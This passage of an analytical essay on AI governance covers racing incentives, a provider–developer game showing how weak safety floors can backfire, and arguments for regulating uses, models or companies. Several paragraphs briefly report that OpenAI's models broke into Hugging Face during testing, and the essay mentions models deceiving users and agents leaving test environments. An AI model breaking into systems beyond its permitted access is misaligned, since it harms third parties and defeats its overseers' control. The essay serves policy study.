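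Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the competition to match, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more informative. Forcing each racing lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent would only reduce the risk to about 54 percent. One lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would not slow down as much.

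Self-interest can sometimes restrain a race between firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. If they get too far ahead of that knowledge, they risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both race when the risk is low and hold back without government intervention when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a lead before the other responds. The disaster in the model ruins the firms themselves, so the result is less reassuring about harms that firms would survive.

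Company disclosures fit the idea of a race fairly well, though most of the detail comes from Anthropic. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the company said new models drive usage and therefore revenue. It released one of them ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

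In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research to safety. The share was 12 percent for research done by AI, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, which adds that the company counted work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20 percent of its computing power to one safety programme, and that a group of researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Nobody knows the right share, so 6 percent does not prove underinvestment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers more telling evidence, saying that the company would expect its figures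 to shift if the industry coordinated on a slower pace.

### Reputation and the demands of business customers

Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" safe AI, but it conceded, Wang and Soni report, that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. There are good reasons to expect some reward. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggested that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract staff and customers, and a major accident could drive both away.

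Companies do react to bad publicity. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 OpenAI also promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. Reputation may explain part of this response, but so may fear of regulation or real concern about the models, and OpenAI paused training only after the break-in.

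Companies can also free-ride on the industry's reputation. Anthropic has warned that a serious incident at any leading lab could damage the whole industry (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). If so, a careless company bears only part of the loss of trust it causes, and being careful doesn't fully protect a company's name. Newcomers also have less reputation to lose. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that this helps them enter the market, because they can give more weight to performance while the established company has to guard its reputation.

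Business customers will pay much more for a model they prefer. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* describes data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many providers' models. In July 2026 Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending there for 30 percent of the tokens, so its average price per token was more than four times that of the other providers. Such prices could fund a lot of safety work. But the data don't show why customers chose Anthropic, and Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models were less useful than competitors', which suggests that customers chose it mainly for performance.

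Customers can also only reward safety they can recognise. Qian and colleagues note that buyers can't easily predict how often a product will make things up, which lets firms compete less on quality. In their model, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers. A hospital that tests scribes on its own consultations puts some of this pressure on the scribe company, which can pass it on to the model provider. But the hospital has much less reason to test whether the same model would help somebody attack a power grid.

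Some customers want fewer restrictions. The Greek outlet Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's tools in certain offensive operations (*Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). Anthropic's prospectus now lists unfavourable treatment in government purchasing among the risks of its public positions on AI safety.

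## Can rules for applications alone make products less safe?

If model providers spend too little on safety, a government could set a safety floor for finished products without regulating the providers. For example, it could require every AI scribe to catch a certain share of medication changes and let the scribe companies work out how. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that such a rule can backfire, leaving a product less safe than it would be with no rule. The provider knows that the law will force its customers to do more safety work, so it does less itself. In Tsoy's model of the same supply chain, however, safety floors never reduce investment.

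### A game between a provider and a developer

The simplest version of the game appears in an earlier preprint, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. One provider trains a model, one application developer builds a product on it, and safety is the only thing either of them can improve. Events happen in this order:

1. The government announces a floor for the model, F_p, and a floor for the finished product, F_a. Either can be zero.
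2. The companies agree how to split the product's revenue. The provider gets a share δ, between 0 and 1, and the developer gets the rest.
3. The provider raises the model's safety from 0 to s₀.
4. The developer raises it further, to s₁. It can add safety but not remove any.
5. The product goes on sale and the companies divide the revenue.

Either company can quit instead, and then neither earns anything.

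Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r·s₁, where r is what they pay for each unit of safety. Each company pays for its own work. The cost grows with the square of the amount, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. With c₀ and c₁ for how expensive the work is to each company, the profits are:

Provider: δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

Developer: (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

The developer moves last. Without a floor, it adds safety until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which happens once it has added (1 − δ)r/(2c₁). This amount does not depend on s₀, so the developer adds as much to a safe model as to an unsafe one. If that would leave the product below the floor, it does just enough to comply:

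s₁ = max(F_a, s₀ + (1 − δ)r/(2c₁))

It quits if complying would mean a loss, which is the case when s₀ is below F_a − √((1 − δ)r·F_a/c₁).

The provider foresees this and chooses the most profitable of three options. It can do the amount it would choose without any rule, δr/(2c₀). It can do the bare minimum, which is either F_p or the least that keeps the developer from quitting, whichever is higher. Or it can quit.

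### What each kind of floor does

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly. The table shows what the preprint's formulas give for five rules. The preprint works out only the first and last rows, and the others are calculated here the same way.

| Rule | Provider's work | Developer's work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
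| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Application floor of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Application floor of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Provider floor of 0.5 and application floor of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the provider does some safety work because the product would otherwise sell for less. The developer adds 0.25 regardless of what the provider contributes, so anything the provider leaves out is missing from the final product. Under a rule requiring the application to reach a safety level of 0.40, the developer will supply all 0.40 itself if the provider does nothing, because it still makes a small profit. The provider therefore gains by doing nothing, since it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue.

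Only application floors between 0.375 and 0.5 make the product less safe in this example. Under a lower floor, the provider would lose more in revenue than it saved. A floor of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, because the product then has to be at least as safe as it was without a rule. So the risky floors are ones the product already meets, and a government might choose such a floor because it looks harmless.

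A strict application floor makes the product safer, but at the developer's expense. When the floor is 1, the provider does just enough work to keep the developer from quitting, and the developer earns nothing. A real scribe company in that position would probably leave the market at the first unexpected cost. The provider earns more than twice what it earned without a rule, and it would earn the most under a floor of about 1.1. Above 2, the companies can't make a combined profit, so the product disappears.

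### Why some weak floor always backfires

Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple game, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue, some application floor below the unregulated level makes the product less safe, whatever the costs and however much customers pay for safety.

The proof considers a floor just below the level of safety that the product would reach without a rule. If the provider cuts back and leaves the developer to fill the gap, final safety falls only slightly, and so does revenue. But the provider's saving is substantial. The developer was making a profit, so it will take on a good deal more work before it quits. When the provider still has to do some work to keep the developer in business, cutting back pays if

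0 < δ(1 − δ)r²/(2c₀c₁) + (1 − δ)²r²/(4c₁²)

and this is true whenever customers pay something for safety and both companies share the revenue.

The theorem establishes only that such a floor exists, and the range of such floors can be narrow. With costs and r still at 1, a provider that gets 10 percent of the revenue cuts back only under floors between 0.475 and 0.5. A provider that gets 80 percent cuts back under floors from about 0.30 to 0.5, so a badly chosen floor could reduce the product's safety by up to 40 percent. Backfiring is therefore a greater danger when the provider has most of the bargaining power.

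### Floors for both companies

In the last row of the table, both companies earn more than they would without a rule, even though the law only removes options. Each company bears the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so without a rule each stops at 0.25. Their combined profit is highest when each does 0.5, and both floors are set at that level.

The companies can't reach this outcome through promises. If the provider did 0.5 because it trusted the developer's promise, the developer would earn more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its word. The provider would then earn 0.125 and the developer 0.3125, the same as under a provider floor alone. The provider expects this, so it doesn't do the extra work. When the law binds both companies, each can rely on the other, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device.

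Two floors are not enough if the provider's floor is too low. With a provider floor of 0.1 and an application floor of 0.45, the provider does 0.1, the developer stops once the product reaches 0.45, and the product is again less safe than it was without a rule. A provider floor of 0.25 prevents this, because the developer always adds at least 0.25 of its own. So the law only has to stop the provider from doing less than it already does.

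The preprint suggests that the value of commitment might explain why some companies call for regulation. The table also suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that the provider and the developer would each rather have the law bind the other. Of the five rules, the strict floor for applications alone earns the provider the most, and the floor for the provider alone earns the developer the most. The paired floors are second best for both.

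A contract that set minimum safety levels could in principle have the same effect as the two floors. Laufer and colleagues point out that such a contract could leave both companies better off, and that their result also shows a weakness in simple revenue-sharing contracts. But each company would need to be able to check the other's work, which would be hard for a scribe company that can't inspect the model it rents.

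The effect of an application rule also depends on what it requires. The floors in this game set a safety level for the finished product, no matter who does the work. Suppose the law instead required the developer to do 0.40 units of work itself, however safe the model already was. The provider would still earn half the revenue from every unit it added, so it would still do 0.25 units, and the product would reach 0.65. A duty to run clinical tests before every release is more like this requirement than like a maximum error rate, so under the game's formulas it should be less likely to backfire.

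### When customers care more about performance

Few hospitals buy a scribe mainly because it is safe. In a revised preprint of June 2025, Laufer and colleagues replaced the simple game with one in which both companies also invest in performance. The version published in *PNAS* in July 2026 keeps this change. In the new game, customers pay separately for performance and safety, and work on one can make the other cheaper or more expensive.

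There is still some minimum safety requirement for applications that makes the product less safe whenever both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. They would do so if work on either quality does not make the other too much more expensive. If each quality costs 1 and customers pay equally for both, the number that measures this interference has to be below 1. If customers pay a tenth as much for safety as for performance, it has to be below 0.1. The result therefore covers fewer cases as customers value safety less relative to performance.

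The theorem as printed in *PNAS* seems to contain a slip. It places the floor that backfires just below the provider's own unregulated level of safety. In the worked example, that floor would be just under 0.25, which would give the provider no reason to change anything. The article's argument and example only work if the floor is just below the unregulated safety of the final product.

In the simple game, if customers pay only a fifth as much for safety, the product reaches 0.1 without a rule, and only floors between 0.075 and 0.1 backfire. If customers pay nothing for safety, the companies do no safety work without a rule, so a floor cannot reduce it. Backfiring is therefore a concern mainly for harms that customers notice and pay to avoid, such as errors in clinical notes. Hospitals pay little or nothing extra for a model that refuses to help build weapons, so a weak rule could hardly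 reduce that kind of safety work, though it might not achieve much either.

Laufer and colleagues also tested whether companies could avoid the problem by renegotiating. They solved 49,686 games, one for each combination of 507 pairs of floors and 98 ways of splitting the revenue. The companies learned the rule before agreeing on a split. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the split: the highest total profit, the highest product of the two profits, and the best result for the company that earned less. Under each method, at least one pair of floors still made the product less safe. But this happened only in a narrow range of floors, and the loss of safety was modest. A wider range of floors left both companies better off. The highest total profit again came from floors of 0.5 and 1.

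One case from the first preprint helps explain why the loss of safety is modest. With an application floor of 0.49, the split that maximizes the companies' total profit gives the provider about 88 percent of the revenue. The developer can then afford only about half the work, so the provider has to do the other half to keep the developer in business. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. But the developer earns nothing under this split, and it is unclear why it would agree to it.

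### Rules that cover only some fields

Many application rules apply to one field, such as medicine, while the provider sells the same model across many fields. The first preprint gives an example with one provider and developers in three fields, where setting the same application floor for all three lowers final safety in two of them. A floor that is strict for one product can be weak for another that was already safer.

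A floor for one field can also make products in other fields less safe. Suppose the provider in the worked example serves two identical developers, one selling to hospitals and one to travel agencies. Under the formulas, without a rule, the provider contributes 0.5 and both products reach a final safety of 0.75. If the government sets a floor of 0.70 for the hospital product only, the provider cuts its contribution to 0.25. The hospital product's safety falls to 0.70, and the travel product's falls to 0.50 even though no rule applies to the travel product.

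Even a strict floor has this side effect here. A hospital floor of 1 makes the hospital product safer but still leaves the travel product at about 0.54. The provider's safety work benefits both products, so the provider has less reason to do it once the law guarantees the safety of one. Someone who evaluated the rule only in hospitals would conclude that it had succeeded.

### Why floors do not backfire in Tsoy's model

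Tsoy's result applies to both application floors and provider floors. In the example with 20 firms, each product reaches a safety level of 100, of which the provider supplies 5. An application floor of 90 changes nothing because the products already exceed it. A floor of 150 makes each firm add 145 instead of 95, while the provider still supplies 5.

A safety floor for applications can even lead the model's provider to contribute more to safety. With 800 firms and a floor of 150, the provider raises its own contribution from 126 to 150, because any shortfall would cost all 800 firms money and the provider can charge them for avoiding that cost.

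Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's simplified costs and its lack of a direct representation of competition between developers or the bargaining process. Bargaining alone can't explain the difference, since some floors still backfired when Laufer and colleagues let the companies negotiate their shares. How developers respond to the provider's work seems more important.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the provider supplies. If the provider does less, the product is less safe and earns less, so the provider has a reason to keep working on safety. A weak floor removes that reason by forcing the developer to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, firms top up safety to a fixed target, so they fill the gap without any law. The provider already takes advantage of this, so a floor below the target gives it no new opportunity to do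 less.

The two models therefore also give different results for rules on providers. In the table, a provider floor of 0.5 raises the provider's work by 0.25 and final safety by the same amount. In Tsoy's example, a rule that made the provider increase its data from 25 units to 400 would raise its contribution from 5 to 20. Each firm would then cut its own work from 95 to 80, and the product would stay at 100. The rule would make products safer only if the provider's contribution alone exceeded 100, which would take more than 10,000 units. Critics who cite the first model against application floors are therefore making the opposite assumption about developers from critics who cite the second against provider floors.

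The effect of a floor also depends on how the provider is paid. With a fixed share of revenue, the provider is paid for the safety of the final product, regardless of who did the work. In Tsoy's model, the fee rises with the amount the provider's own work saves each firm. A binding floor pushes developers into more expensive safety work, so they will pay the provider more for work that spares them that expense. If the game with a fixed revenue share used this kind of fee instead, the provider would have no reason to cut back, and weak floors would not backfire there either.

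Real contracts probably fall in between. A provider that charges per token earns more when its customers' products sell well, much as it would with a revenue share. It may also be able to charge more for a model that needs less checking.

### What evidence would help

Neither model measures the effect of an actual law. Laufer and colleagues say their results show what can happen and are not direct policy prescriptions. They did not fit their costs or prices to data. Tsoy's result on floors also depends on the assumption of perfect enforcement.

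Laufer and colleagues draw a real-world parallel with Amazon's delivery contractors. Journalists have documented fatal crashes involving these contractors and the strict financial and managerial demands Amazon placed on them. Amazon denies liability and says the contractors are responsible. Some labour regulators favour treating both Amazon and the contractor as employers, which resembles a pair of floors. The case shows that a powerful company can leave legal duties to a weaker one. To be an example of backfiring, it would also have to show that Amazon would have done more for safety if its contractors had had fewer duties, and it doesn't show that.

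Better evidence could come from what application developers do when a provider releases a safer model. If scribe companies keep all their own checks and their products become safer, they are behaving like the developer in Laufer and colleagues' game. If they drop some checks and their error rates stay the same, they are adding only enough safety to reach a target. The intensive care experiment by Verma and colleagues can't show which of these happens, because the researchers kept the prompt fixed when they switched models. A useful study would follow commercial products through several model upgrades and record their error rates and what the developers spend on testing.

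Researchers could also study how providers respond when an application rule takes effect. They could do this in the European Union, where the main rules for applications start later than the duties for model providers. A study could test successive models without the safeguards that application developers add, and compare safety improvements in fields with new rules, such as medicine, with those in other fields. If providers were leaving safety work to their customers, improvement should slow in the regulated fields. The comparison would miss a slowdown that affected every field at once, as in the hospital and travel example. It would also be hard to attribute a slowdown to the rules, because there are few providers and their models change for many other reasons.

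Contracts would show how providers earn money from safety, but companies usually keep them confidential. A regulator could ask to see them and check whether fees depend on tested safety and who pays when a product fails a legal test. It could also measure how safe products are before setting a floor. The first model predicts that a floor will backfire if most scribes already do slightly better than it requires, and the case for also applying rules to the provider is strongest then.

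Backfiring could be less likely than the simple game implies, for two reasons. Laufer and colleagues expect competition between providers to help, because a developer that has to meet a legal floor would prefer a model that already comes close to it. A scribe company also often can't repair a flaw in a model it rents, although the game treats the two companies' work as interchangeable. If the flaw keeps the product below the floor, the developer can't sell the product, and a provider that left the repair to its customer would lose the revenue. So backfiring is most plausible when either company could fix the error and developers have few other models to choose from.

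## Why do some argue for regulating uses or companies instead of models?

A minimum safety standard for models is only useful if someone can tell how safe a model is. Many critics of model-level duties think no one can, because safety depends on how people use the model. They would regulate uses, such as hiring or medical care, instead of models. Others would regulate the companies that train the most advanced models, with rules that cover the whole company rather than each model.

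### Can a model be safe on its own?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, begin with the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary, and the harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email.

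Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with biological weapons and propaganda. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about laboratory work, so a model that could never help them would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A model that refused to write anything false would still be useful to a propagandist. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of harmful websites, for example, work no matter who or what wrote the message.

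Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say the argument is weaker for bias and accidents, and that it makes sense to study the model itself when people rely on it too much for medical or legal advice. So their argument applies much better to phishing than to an AI medical scribe that leaves out a drug.

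Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations also leave a good deal for providers to do. They want testers to find out what new things a model lets attackers do, so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a company that discovers its model can hack must then admit to releasing it knowingly, and so is better off not looking. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. An analyst who sees hundreds of requests from one account can judge the user's purpose far better than a model can from a single request.

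The duties to look for dangerous abilities and watch for abuse apply whatever customers build. The argument is therefore a reason against certifying a model as safe, but not against imposing these duties.

Defences outside the model also take time to build, and email scanners have had a couple of decades to improve. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws. Ball recounts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that two years later Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its hacking abilities and gave it first to companies that could use it to patch important software. Only Anthropic, as the model's provider, could give these companies a head start, even though the patches themselves were a defence outside the model.

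### Rules that are broad but shallow

Older AI systems mostly did one job, such as scoring loan applicants or job candidates. These jobs raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover many of them. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have no common purpose. The same model can write children's stories, where the risk is unsuitable content; draft contracts, where the risk is leaked client secrets; and write code, where the risk is security holes.

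These uses mostly share technical features, such as the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. Regulators like these measures because they are easy to check, but they are poor guides to harm. A threshold for computing power could miss a system that spreads misinformation but took little computing power to train, and it could cover a harmless climate model. Rules that apply to every use therefore tend to be broad but lack substance.

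Companies can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits, and their risks may have been as large or larger.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford CRFM, a research centre for foundation models, made the related objection in *Drawing Lines* (2023) that training computation measures the resources put into a model rather than its effects on society. He preferred to rank models by those effects, for example by counting how many high-risk products depend on each one. Makers of those products would have to name the underlying model in a public register. But he conceded that a model's effects can be counted only after its release, which is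 too late to influence how the provider trained it.

Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules on uses must be impractical for the risk, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule must exceed its costs. They suggest that catastrophic risks can justify such rules, much as governments regulate nuclear plants in technical detail rather than wait for a meltdown and then assign blame.

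A rule can also be demanding without depending on what a model is used for. Protecting a model's weights from theft, or keeping an agent inside its test environment, takes a lot of work and is equally useful whether customers write stories or contracts. The objection is strongest against rules about quality, such as a maximum error rate for every model, because an error that is acceptable in a story may be dangerous in a prescription.

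### Who gets to build the strongest models?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, worries more about power. In 2023 a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for advanced models and possibly licences to develop them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard argues that these measures could make a powerful technology more dangerous.

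Howard reasons that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as a computer maker cannot guarantee that its computers will never be used for blackmail. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while people inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, anyone who wants power will try to join such a company, steal the weights or train a rival model, which Howard thought at the time would cost about $100 million. The restriction would then stop ordinary researchers and defenders but not the most determined or richest people.

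A licensing board would also decide who may build the technology, so established companies would have a strong incentive to influence its decisions. Open-weight models could hardly qualify for a license, because anyone can retrain them after release. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications, require companies to disclose how they built their models, and check AI systems before anyone connects them to sensitive infrastructure.

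Some later events support him. Hugging Face's staff had to fall back on an open-weight model to analyse the attack on them. In June 2026 the US government also restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI strategy, called the result a licensing system in all but name. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

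The government has exercised arbitrary control over models even without a law on advanced models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that it used export controls against Anthropic and reportedly put pressure on OpenAI, then lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal talks. Published requirements might have limited this control.

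A government can also regulate models without making developers get a licence. It can require tests, secure storage and incident reports, and it can exempt small developers and university researchers. This approach answers most of Howard's worry about a licensing board, but it helps less with large open-weight models, whose developers give up control on release.

Howard wrote that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That premise is harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face during testing. Howard could reply that an agent connected to other computers is already in use, even inside a laboratory. But then a law on uses would have to cover the provider's own experiments, which in practice would make it a law on development. His advice not to hurry is also harder to defend. He cited a forecast that gave transformative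 AI less than a 1 percent chance by 2043, but within three years Anthropic was withholding Mythos.

### How far does existing law go?

Fraud is a crime whether a person or a model writes the fraudulent letter. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rely on existing laws by default, applied industry by industry. He says he considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues more generally that policymakers should ask where a risk arises and whether their remedy addresses that point.

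The best reason to rely on existing law is that the people who apply it know their fields. Medical regulators know how a wrong dose reaches a patient, biosecurity officials know which materials a weapon requires, and courts have spent decades working out when copying is unlawful. Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI policy would sideline these experts, even though a rule that works in one field may do harm in another.

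Ramzanali and Lenhart think this approach builds up "regulatory debt", which grows when a government applies laws written for other purposes and industries to new technology. They want a new expert agency that would require safety testing, protect data and encourage competition. They don't think rules for a few leading AI companies would be enough either, because those rules would leave out surrounding markets like cloud computing and search.

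Existing laws can also depend on obstacles that AI removes. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing the steps from a harmful idea to the harm itself and asking what stops people at each step. Biosecurity law mostly controls dangerous materials and laboratories. If AI only makes the scientific literature easier to understand, those controls still work. If it shows people how to make a weapon from unregulated materials, the law protects much less. Whether existing law is enough is therefore a factual question, and the answer can differ between dangers.

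### The European proposal of 2023

France, Germany and Italy tried to write the case for regulating only uses into the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original 2021 plan for the Act had no rules for foundation models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added a long list of duties (Kroet 2024, *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*). The three governments circulated a counter-proposal in November 2023. Its central claim was that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself.

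Germany, France and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation". According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), developers would have had to publish a model card describing each model's abilities and limits, and a public body could have checked the cards. Developers would have faced no penalties at first. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that penalties could have followed only after repeated breaches of a code of conduct.

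Industrial policy was part of the motive. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to compete at the top level. Foo Yun Chee of Reuters later reported that the developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied their governments.

In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, welcomed lighter treatment for start-ups that train models. But it wanted outside assessments of the dominant providers, because it expected they would otherwise leave the work of compliance to their smaller customers. The think tank CFG similarly objected in *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* that the companies building the most powerful models would face the fewest rules.

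The proposal failed when negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept duties for models alongside the rules for uses. Germany dropped its objections at the end of January. France followed after it secured regular updates to the threshold for systemic-risk models and more attention to trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024.

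### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies. They agree that models are a poor target for regulation, but they think uses are too, because users can't usually detect that a model has learned to deceive people, and legislators can't list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. Their proposal covers the new risks of the most advanced AI and leaves room for other rules on narrower systems and particular uses.

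Their sample law covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on developing AI with broad, human-like abilities in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is only an illustration. Ball has argued elsewhere that research spending is a practical measure because it is tax-deductible and companies already track it carefully.

People who favor regulating uses or companies object mainly that a threshold based on training computation quickly becomes outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which performed better when given more computing power to think about each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

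Regulators would also have to decide whether training includes using one model to generate training data for another, restarting a failed training run, or continuing to train a model after release. States could define training differently, and companies could design their training to stay just below the regulatory threshold.

A threshold based on dangerous abilities would have a worse problem, because a company could avoid regulation by not testing for them. Under a spending threshold, a company that spends enough is covered regardless of its test results.

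Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something the maker does later, so it makes sense to approve each medicine. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own controls fail, so governments supervise the bank. They think AI is more like banking, because providers have to keep up with new attacks and one weakness can spread through many of their systems. Their proposal could cover several events that rules about individual models may miss:

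- A foreign government steals a new training method without taking any model.
- An employee sabotages the company's safety systems, or the company quietly abolishes an internal safety check.
- The company runs hundreds of small models as a team, and none of them reaches the threshold alone.
- The company uses a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets.
- One model is a skilled agent that knows nothing secret about pathogens, another is weak but has that knowledge, and the danger comes from combining them.

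Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Providers constantly retrain and combine their models. Under a company-level rule, they could report important new abilities at regular intervals and major decisions in between. A provider could not avoid a report by calling a new model an update.

Regulating companies would have covered OpenAI's unreleased models before the Hugging Face break-in. Whether it would have prevented the break-in depends on what the law required, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. The options they mention range from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Between those extremes, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors. Many of these duties would still concern models, so the proposal changes which companies are covered more than what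 they would have to do.

A company could try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and only a handful of developers would be involved.

The bigger gap is that companies that spend less could also build dangerous models. If many cheaper models could help someone build a biological weapon, supervising only the largest developers would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of advanced AI. The gap will matter more if hacking abilities spread to other developers' models, as OpenAI expects.

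In 2023, Bommasani rejected developer size as a criterion. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups with few employees but much influence, while some large companies built only narrow models. A spending threshold largely avoids both problems because it measures spending on general-purpose AI, not the number of employees. But it would not cover a small company whose model was cheap to develop and ends up in thousands of products.

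### Where the sides part

The biggest disagreement is about which harms matter most. People mainly worried about wrong doses and unfair hiring have reason to favor regulating uses, because the hospital or employer is close to the harm and a specialist regulator probably already exists. The case is weaker for weapons or models that escape control, because there may be no deployer to regulate and no chance to correct a mistake.

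Opinion moved towards the second group in 2025 and 2026. Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, reports that Ball opposed SB 1047 but supports its successor, SB 53. After the Mythos announcement, Ball wrote that a laissez-faire approach was unlikely to work, though he still opposed a single licensing body and wanted private organisations to do much of the checking. He also reports in his newsletter that the Trump administration restricted two companies' models about seven months after drafting an executive order that dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a stake in the outcome. Lorica still prefers to regulate uses, but he thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop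 the next ones. He questions who would set the criteria.

The sides also disagree about whether anyone can test a model without a use in mind. A system that predicts loan defaults has a clear task, so testers can compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Wang and colleagues point out that tests of general-purpose models often use multiple-choice questions that look little like real work, and that results change with the prompt and any further training. This is a serious problem for a test meant to show that a model is safe in a clinic, but it matters less for a test of hacking. A model that breaks into a realistic practice system has that ability regardless of how customers use it. A failed attempt is less informative, since the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing power. Tests without a particular use in mind are therefore better at finding dangerous abilities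 than at ruling them out.

Finally, each approach places the work of compliance on different companies. Supporters of use-based rules want to leave model developers free to experiment, but these rules can require paperwork from a very large number of businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI could materially affect someone's access to work, loans or other services. The bill defined these uses so broadly that a company might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

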